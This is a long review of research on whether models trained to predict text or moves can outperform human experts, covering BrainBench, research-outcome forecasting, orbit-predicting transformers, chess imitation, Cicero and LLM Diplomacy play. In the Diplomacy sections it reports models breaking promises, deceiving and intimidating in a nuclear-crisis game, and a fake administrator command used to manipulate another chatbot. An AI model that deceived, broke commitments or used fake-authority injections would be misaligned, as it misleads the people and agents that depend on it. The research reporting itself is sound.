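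A model might do well only because it had seen the real abstracts. Luo and colleagues first compared each text's perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a model easily predicts a text that zlib compresses badly, it has probably memorised that text. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Neither did papers known to be in some models' training data, so this check might miss a text that a model had seen only once.

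Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones had more time to get into training data. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and every BrainBench abstract, and it still beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues continued training Mistral's 7-billion-weight model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, and its score rose by 3 percent. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the altered result, which shows that they also used the methods and background.

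These findings are hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The models learned about experimental outcomes only from text that reported them, yet they predicted new outcomes better than people in the field.

However, BrainBench is easier than forecasting. Scientists write an abstract when they already know the result, so even the background sentences may hint at it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench, although they process the conclusion before the methods. Probability theory partly explains this, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and for an ideal model this product is the same in either direction. So BrainBench measures how well the parts of an abstract fit together, while a forecaster who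 has only the methods has less information.

Models also seem to use different clues from people. The difficulty of the pairs had a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and experts.

### Forecasts made before the results

BrainBench's models are now several generations old, and later tests have mostly used systems with post-training. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

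Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of many survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, but it was low for field experiments and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women.

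*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids the hints that an abstract may contain by having models forecast from pre-registrations, the plans that researchers file before they have results. The results came out after the models' training data ended. The paper reports small errors across a broad range of interventions. But its 3,068 forecasts cover only 39 papers, and forecasts about the same paper probably tend to be right or wrong together.

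Models do much worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got 14 to 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. Some models beat the experts, but *SciPredict* concludes that all the models are far too inaccurate to guide laboratory work.

Such forecasts would be useful to AI researchers, because most of their ideas fail and testing one is expensive. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call BrainBench's task easy and set one they consider more realistic. Their system receives descriptions of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions contain no results. The test has 1,585 pairs, and in each pair at least one idea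 was published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the model underlying the system.

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent before special training, even with a program that searched older papers for it. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, which understates the result a little. They asked each question twice with the ideas in opposite order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25 percent.

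Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, each labeled with the winning idea, and it reached 77 percent. The same training raised GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, so the examples alone were evidently not enough. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and has more recent knowledge of research. Pretraining may have given GPT-4.1 much of what it needed, but it could use this for the task only after training on outcomes.

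The result bears on Christiano's question of whether models think best by copying human reasoning or by predicting directly. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that had led to the right answer, it scored 48 percent, far below the system that only named a winner. They think the reasoning was poor because the model had been close to guessing when it wrote it.

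The comparison with people is based on few cases. On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right. Groups of five experts got 22 by majority vote, and picking the best expert for each topic afterwards would have given 27. The system also got 21 of 33 right on unpublished ideas that researchers had spent about 100 hours each trying out. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

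*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since found that small models with similar training match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. Its data come from public leaderboards, and it does not measure whether the forecasts help anyone find better ideas.

### A model of orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later found laws that imply these ellipses and can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns something like Newton's laws.

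They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million weights and learned from 20 billion tokens. When it predicted positions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

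Next, they trained the network further to give the force on a planet. Newton's law for this force is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the orbits of our own solar system with the true force at 1 percent of the points, and asked for the force at the others. Its answers were poor. A simple program that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities, and looked up the two most similar known cases, did well with the same amount of data.

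To find out what rule the network was using, the researchers trained it on force strengths from thousands of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that tries many formulas and keeps one that fits well, on its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The regression recovered Newton's law all five times when they ran it on the simple program's answers.

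Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test that did not rely on force. They made 100 small datasets, each containing a different quantity computed from the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. If the network organised orbits by these properties, its copies should have treated physically similar situations alike. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

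The strange formulas are weaker evidence against the network than they seem. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the mass from the positions, and the simple program was given the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the masses from the problem, and the network still failed. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

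Another objection is that the network never needed the law. With a long record of positions, it can fit a curve and follow it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) blames the failure on this long record and on the division of coordinates into tokens, and finds that a network with only a short record does develop a model based on forces. A little mechanics shows why this might be. If the network knows only the last two positions, the next one is approximately

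xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network can predict the curve of the orbit only by working out a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. So prediction can lead to something like Newton's law, but in this case only after researchers had removed an easier way to predict.

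Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and nearly every move the networks predicted was legal. When they trained one network further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong place, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict a legal move, which was still a good deal. After further training to tell which colour had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that had not.

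The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* objects to calling a small network trained only on orbits a "foundation model", because the term should mean a large model with many uses. However, Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet, with force values for ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text covers physics extensively. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and newer models may do better. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

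### Models that know nothing after a certain year

A modern model can state Newton's law because the law is in its training data, so asking for a known law doesn't test whether the model can discover one. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that avoids this problem. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

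Asking a current model to forget later events isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did not write convincingly as people of the past when prompted to. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model trained on accounts of how a war ended may give a suspiciously good account of the war's first month.

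Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The main ones in English and German-named projects vary in size:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |

*Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie as one of the largest such models. Talkie's developers used conventional software to convert scanned pages into text, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into an old document. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which gives the figures for Ranke-4B, presents Polish models built from pre-1918 text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese.

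So far the published tests mainly check that the cut-off works. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well, while Llama 3.1, a modern model of similar size, showed little change across the period. This is good evidence that little later knowledge leaked into TypewriterLM, but it doesn't test whether the model can discover anything.

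Nobody has reported a historical model that passes Hassabis's test. A failure would mean little at present, because Talkie learned from less than a fifth as much text as Chinchilla did in 2022, and old books and journals are in limited supply. If a base model passed, the result would be far more informative, since it would refute the strong conclusion for one of the hardest cases in science.

A smaller test would use BrainBench's method. In 1919 astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight during an eclipse. General relativity predicts about 1.7 arcseconds, while Einstein's 1911 calculation, made before he had the full theory, gave about half that. Researchers could give a model with a 1911 cut-off two reports of the eclipse, one with each figure. A good predictor of the text of 1911 should rate the report with the smaller, wrong figure as more likely, which illustrates the typicality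 doubt. Even if the model favoured the larger figure, that choice would not give researchers the idea that gravity curves space and time.

### Predicting, explaining and choosing what to test

A model can pick the true result from two without having learned a law that explains it. If hundreds of papers report that damage to a certain brain region impairs memory, a model will correctly predict that the next paper will report the same. BrainBench can't show whether a model has learned a theory of memory or only many such regularities, because its test papers come from the same field as the papers the models were trained on. The difference shows when a model is asked a different kind of question, as when Vafa and colleagues asked for forces instead of positions. Luo and colleagues write that "Prediction is very important, but not everything," and they expect people to keep supplying the explanations.

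Choosing an experiment is different again, because the most predictable result is often the least worth having. If a model gives a yes-or-no result a probability p, and its probabilities are reliable, running the experiment yields on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. But if the model is wrong about a result it gave 99 percent, the experiment may expose a mistake in the whole literature. Luo and colleagues worry that scientists will drop exactly these studies because a model disagrees with them.

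A model that helps to choose experiments must therefore signal when its predictions are likely to be wrong. In BrainBench, the models were right more often when the gap between the two perplexities was larger. *SciPredict* found no such reliable signal in the models it tested, but the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable.

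The choice is simpler when the aim is to improve a score and the options are already listed, because a good ranking is enough. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Models that also received knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting ranked new ones better, and over several rounds of choosing, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger. With knowledge from other settings, it was 11.6 percent larger. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. This fits the missing-process doubt, because laboratories publish only a small part of what they try.

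## Chess and Diplomacy programs trained on human games

A program that plays a board game has to choose its own moves, while a forecaster only has to predict how an experiment will come out. Because every game ends with a result, researchers can train a program to imitate human players and then check whether it plays better than they do. Some chess programs trained purely by imitation have outplayed the people they imitated. In Diplomacy, a game of alliances and negotiation, the best-known program learned from people how to talk and what to expect of other players, but it used planning and practice against itself to choose its moves.

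### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network had 50 million weights and learned to continue written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", one character at a time. The networks received no rules, view of the board or player ratings, and had no post-training.

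Chess ratings are calculated from results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent against them, counting a draw as half a win. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets, with games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. To rate the networks, they had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

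The networks with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage in *Transcendence* puts the first nearer 1450. A player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93 percent against one rated 1000, so the first network was much stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from. The comparison is slightly indirect, because those players earned their ratings against people and the networks earned theirs against Stockfish. The network with a cap of 1500 did not play better than the players it had learned from.

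Even the first two networks beat their teachers only at low temperatures. The temperature, τ, is a setting in the sampling program that controls how strongly it favours likely moves. If the network gives move v a probability p(v), the sampling program plays it with probability

p_τ(v) = p(v)^(1/τ) / Σ p(u)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible moves u. At τ = 1 the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches 0 it always plays the likeliest move.

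Suppose each teacher plays the right move in a position 60 percent of the time and each of eight wrong moves 5 percent of the time. A network that predicts these teachers perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.6, so at τ = 1 it plays that move 60 percent of the time. At τ = 0.75 it does so 77 percent of the time, and at τ = 0.001 practically 100 percent. Lowering τ works like a vote among the teachers, in which the right move wins because the mistakes split the remaining votes.

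Lowering the temperature doesn't help when the teachers all make the same mistakes. If they all find the right move in six positions out of ten and all fall into the same trap in the other four, the network will be right 60 percent of the time at any temperature, just like each teacher. A low temperature can even make the network play worse. If 55 percent of players fall into a trap and 45 percent avoid it, a network that always plays the most likely move will fall into it every time.

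The real networks were somewhere between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games played by the network with the 1000 cap and compared the moves it would choose at three temperatures, using Stockfish to judge them:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
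| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from the highest value to the lowest improved the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from a small share of positions where the improvement was much larger, which suggests that the network gained mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. Even at the lowest temperature, it chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, so voting had removed only some of the errors.

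Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for this kind of improvement. At τ = 1, a perfect imitator's expected score is the average of its teachers' scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's score. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. They also show that a network can outplay its teacher even when it has only one, if that teacher knows the right moves but sometimes makes random mistakes.

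The researchers think the network with the 1500 cap failed because the players it learned from made less varied moves. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In a sample of the games, moves did become less varied as the cap rose, but this was measured only in positions that occurred at least 100 times. These are mostly openings and endgames, so the measurement misses the middle of the game, where many games are decided.

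The network's design may also have limited its rating. The two successful networks reached about the same rating despite learning from different players, and 1500 may be close to the best that a network with 50 million weights can do without being given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help to tell the two explanations apart.

These results make the typicality doubt more precise. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, and it made the networks play better than the typical player. Few critics of imitation would have expected that. But a low temperature removes rare good moves along with blunders. Suppose that one player in twenty sees a winning sacrifice and most of the others make the same safe move. At τ = 1 the network plays the sacrifice 5 percent of the time, and at a low temperature it almost never does.

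### Selecting among experts and combining what they know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from: voting among them (skill denoising), selecting the right expert for each question (skill selection) and combining what different experts know (skill generalization). To test these, they invented a fictional world of people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it, each with some true and some false beliefs. They then trained existing language models on this text and had them complete statements about that world.

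In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts, and the errors were random. A model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80 percent of the time at temperature 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer while the other 80 made different mistakes, so the correct answer was the most common one. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20 percent.

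Voting fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 10 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 95 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text exactly is right 86 percent of the time, even at temperature 1. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right only half the time. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat both of them this way only if

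E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the chance that this expert wrote the text about it, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects.

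Combining facts from different experts is harder. One expert may know which town a woman was born in and another may know who the town's mayor is, so neither can name the mayor of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the experts' separate facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert did know, to show the model what such questions look like. It correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations often occur together. Describing the facts in more varied words raised the score to 37 percent. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the town where the woman was born, it got more than 60 percent right.

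Of denoising, selection and combining, only combining can produce an answer that no teacher knew. In denoising, the right move or fact is already the most common choice, and in selection at least one expert knows it. Even combined answers follow from facts that somebody had written down, as would a curve that a model drew from a hundred laboratories' separate results. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a model can do science. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

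Another route is to train on records that include a measure of how well each attempt went. A network called Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from such records, and a user can then specify a better result than any it was trained on and ask it to continue. The result comes before the actions, as in the texts that Shlomi's argument treats as especially instructive. But the request works only if the network has learned what produces good results, not just what records with good results look like.

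Chess programs that practise against themselves have become much stronger than those that imitate human games. The network with the 1000 cap still lost more often than it won against the lowest level of Stockfish that it faced, while AlphaZero, which learned through self-play, far surpassed the Stockfish of its day at full strength. Self-play can replace human examples altogether in chess because the rules decide who has won and, unlike in Diplomacy, nobody has to cooperate.

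### What Cicero learned from people

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for cities and regions called supply centres. A player who holds a majority wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Armies and fleets can support one another's attacks, including those of other players, so it is hard to make much progress without allies. But promises are not binding, and an ally may attack on any turn.

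*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion weights that had learned from internet text by restoring damaged passages instead of predicting the next token. They trained it further to predict players' messages, using 40,408 games with nearly 13 million messages from the website webDiplomacy. The model received the conversation so far, the state of the board, recent moves and the sender's rating.

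The researchers expected that ordinary training on messages from human Diplomacy games would teach the model to imitate the players but not to outperform them. So they also gave the model an "intent", a list of the moves that the sender and the recipient were planning. To add intents to the old games, they trained another model to infer the likely moves from each conversation, using only cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth. During play, a separate planning program supplied the intent. If the plan was to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model might send Italy a message asking for support there.

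Experts rated messages for 126 game situations from the full model and from two simpler versions. These are the ratings before any filtering:

| What the model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

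Perplexity differs by only 4 percent (about 0.04 nats per token) between the first and last rows, but the share of notably good messages nearly doubles. What matters most to a reader can be a tiny part of the loss, as with the results of drug trials. The improvement also depended on having a plan to express, and the language model did not make that plan.

### The planner and practice games

Cicero had to predict what the other players would do before choosing its own moves. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which means learning to imitate the recorded games. Bakhtin and colleagues found this method brittle, because a cloned model can pick up misleading connections between what players say and what they do. For example, a player who writes "I'll pull back" may have seen that retreat was the best move anyway. A model that learns only from the records may expect a retreat whenever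 it reads those words, even from a player who would gain by attacking.

Their planner therefore assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do. It looks for a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible move, that makes

U = (expected value of π) − λ D(π‖h)

as large as possible. Here h is the policy learned from human games and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from h. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If Q(a) is the expected value of move a, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to h(a)e^(Q(a)/λ).

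Suppose people in some position keep a truce 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the formula predicts an attack 22 percent of the time, barely more than imitation would. With λ = 0.1 the prediction is 40 percent, and with λ = 0.01 it is almost 100 percent. Since the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the planner repeats the calculation for all players until the predictions settle. It then picks Cicero's own move with a lower λ than it uses for the others, so that Cicero can depart more readily from bad human habits.

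The planner also needs an estimate of how good a position is. It learned to make this estimate by reinforcement learning, in practice games that Cicero played against itself without conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues penalised moves in these games that strayed too far from human play, because of problems with an earlier program that learned entirely from self-play. That program was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did badly in games with several people because its way of playing did not fit what human allies expected.

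Neither method was enough on its own. Cicero learned from human games how people talk and what they are likely to do, and it learned from practice games which positions lead to winning. The missing-outcome doubt applies here because a model that only imitates the moves gives a losing player's choices as much weight as a winner's, even though the record includes who won.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives an example of how Cicero's planner responds to dialogue. Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, the planner predicts with 85 percent confidence that England will retreat, and Cicero pulls back too. If England replies angrily, the planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 percent, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh with its fleet while its armies stay on the coast to defend. If England agrees but asks for concessions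 that would leave France exposed, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies on the coast.

The language model still made mistakes, such as contradicting its plan. One bad message made more of them likely, because the model imitates the style of its earlier messages. Bakhtin and colleagues added several filters to catch these. One set of classifiers detected 83 percent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and rejected those that revealed too much to an enemy.

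### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents did not know they were playing with a program, and none of them wrote during a game that they thought Cicero was an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so an average player gets about 14 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five.

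The results show that a system built around a language model can negotiate and win against people, at least in fast games. They don't show how much the language model contributed, because the planner chose the moves in all 40 games. Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn, not how a conversation might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

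Meta had used a similar combination of human data and self-play in Diplodocus, a program for Gunboat Diplomacy, the version without talking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, as saying that Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power early in the game, although people traditionally rely on armies there. In another game it moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players would often treat as an act of war, and ended in a very strong position. A program trained only to imitate human players and set to a low temperature would be unlikely to try either, since few of those players did. These are one insider's examples, chosen because they were striking, but they fit the idea that new strategies came from practice in which success was measured.

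### Better tactics than talk

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's strength came from talking. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats, and told the players that a program was playing. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games, but they filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

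Comparing players of the same country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Turkey, it averaged 6.9, compared with 1.1 for people. But as Italy, which has to coordinate its fleets and armies carefully, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9. Some of these averages come from only a handful of games.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and read Cicero's plans from its internal records. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. People and Cicero each made suggestions in roughly 8 percent of their messages. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time. Cicero had learned from millions of human messages, but its suggestions to people succeeded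 about half as often, 10.9 percent of the time.

But this comparison is not entirely fair to Cicero's messages, because the same words persuade people less when they distrust the program sending them. The players knew that a program was present, became good at spotting it, and treated it differently. They marked about 5 percent of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2 percent of their messages to one another. They also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, although Cicero broke its promises less often than people did, according to software that compared promises with orders. About half of the broken promises that the software flagged were false alarms.

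In a further experiment of 180 games, copies of Cicero filled all seven seats, but only three could send messages. Those three sent normal English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best form of real communication was worth just 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. The uncertainty was large enough that the true effect of communication could have been zero.

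This is good evidence that Cicero could play well without meaningful conversation. Conversation may still be useful against people, who might attack a player that is silent or talks nonsense. The evidence also doesn't rule out that a language model could learn to negotiate, since Cicero's designers built it to be mostly honest and did not have it plan relationships beyond the current turn. Still, Cicero's success is weak support for the idea that predicting human messages teaches a system to win people over, because its clearest advantage was in the part of the game it had practised and been scored on.

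### General language models in negotiation games

Cicero's language model was small by later standards, and newer general models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and freely available models, all of which had some post-training but no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games, while Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights, played the other six countries. Software described the board in words for the models, listed the legal moves and worked out the shortest paths to enemies and supply centres.

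The score adds up the years that a model survives and the supply centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6. Llama 3.3, an older chat model, scored 38.1, and the smallest models scored around 30. The differences near the top are too small to rank the models reliably. Models that people rated highly in ordinary chat also tended to score well, with a correlation of 0.65. Between 6 and 14 percent of orders were invalid.

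Duffy and colleagues infer that strategic reasoning is a natural result of large-scale language modelling. Their experiment can't support so strong a claim, because they did not test base models and o3 had been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. It does show that a system can play Diplomacy coherently without having practised it. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models would do against experienced human players.

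In Diplomacy, small language models often ordered their units to stay where they were, which wastes turns. Mistral-Small did so with 58.9 percent of its orders. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to insist on attacking, the share fell to 24.1 percent. With the most aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, compared with three out of ten before. Its weights had not changed, so its results with the first prompt had greatly understated what it could do. But people wrote the better instructions after watching the model fail, and supplied the piece of strategy it had been missing.

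Duffy and colleagues also found that o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without negotiation, but by only 0.65 points in games with it. The researchers suggest that good relationships held o3 back, because it tended not to take territory from powers it was on good terms with. If so, negotiating well made it harder for o3 to win. With only 20 games per model, though, the change in o3's lead could easily be due to chance.

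Two language models from OpenAI judged that four of the tested models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises, and broke promises of military support most often. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom. But general models often get support orders wrong, so the models may have tried to keep some of these promises and failed.

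In a separate test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile countries, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command succeeded 31 percent of the time. The fake command exploits a weakness in how chatbots follow instructions, so success against Mistral-Small is little evidence of influence over people.

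Further training on Diplomacy can make a general language model considerably stronger at the game. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to play without talking. It played one country against six copies of another program and averaged a score of 23.0 percent, compared with about 14 percent expected from an equally strong player. The opposing programs included Cicero, but all of them played without the planning search that Cicero had used against people, so the score does not show that the fine-tuned model is stronger than the full version of Cicero.

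More recent models have also played a simulated nuclear crisis. In *Shall we play a game?*, Kenneth Payne (2026) describes a game in which two fictional nuclear powers publicly announce their intentions and then choose actions, which may be quite different from what they announced. The models could remember earlier betrayals, tried to deceive and intimidate, and wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. According to Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), the players were versions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, though not the most capable ones available. They modelled their opponents' thinking, showed a grasp of game theory and often escalated.

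Payne designed the game to find out why the models made their choices as well as what they chose. But sceptics would expect a system trained on the writings of strategists to produce pages of fluent strategic reasoning, so the better evidence is whether a model correctly predicts what its opponent will do and gains from it. Semafor cautions against drawing conclusions about real crises, because the scenarios were extreme and often threatened a side with a first strike or annihilation. The models also played one another, so a win shows only that one model did better than another, which may have learned from many of the same books.

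## Planning puzzles and next-word training

A model's score in a game depends on its opponents, its prompt and how well it reads the board, so a loss rarely shows what it failed to learn in training. Planning puzzles remove most of these complications. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a puzzle that a person can solve by tracing a line backwards. The puzzle requires only one real choice, and networks trained on it by next-token prediction did no better than chance at that choice.

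### A star with five arms

The puzzle consists of numbered points joined by arrows. Several arms of equal length lead outwards from a central point. The model receives all the arrows in random order, together with the centre and the last point of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that point. Suppose the centre is 7 and there are five arms:

- 7 → 31 → 12 → 58 → 90
- 7 → 4 → 66 → 23 → 15
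- 7 → 82 → 40 → 9 → 71
- 7 → 55 → 3 → 97 → 28
- 7 → 19 → 76 → 61 → 34

If the goal is 15, the answer is 7, 4, 66, 23, 15. The model is given twenty separate arrows, such as 66 → 23 and 12 → 58, rather than the arms laid out like this. A person would look for the arrow that leads to 15, find that it starts at 23, and work back through 66 to 4. The only choice is the first step out of the centre, since every later point on the way has just one arrow leading out.

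Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 solved puzzles, with different numbers and a different shuffle each time. Two were a small transformer that started from random weights and GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model already pretrained on web text. The third was Mamba, which has a different design. None was trained with human ratings or reinforcement learning. The test puzzles had the same shape as the training puzzles, and the networks solved between 19 and 20 percent of them, about the rate expected from picking one of five arms at random. With two arms they solved about half, and with ten arms about a tenth.

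The networks failed because training gave them the correct earlier points on the path, a method called teacher forcing. When a network learns to predict the third point, it already has the first two, 7 and 4, so it only has to find the arrow that starts at 4 and copy the other end, 66. It can predict 23 and 15 in the same way, without using the goal.

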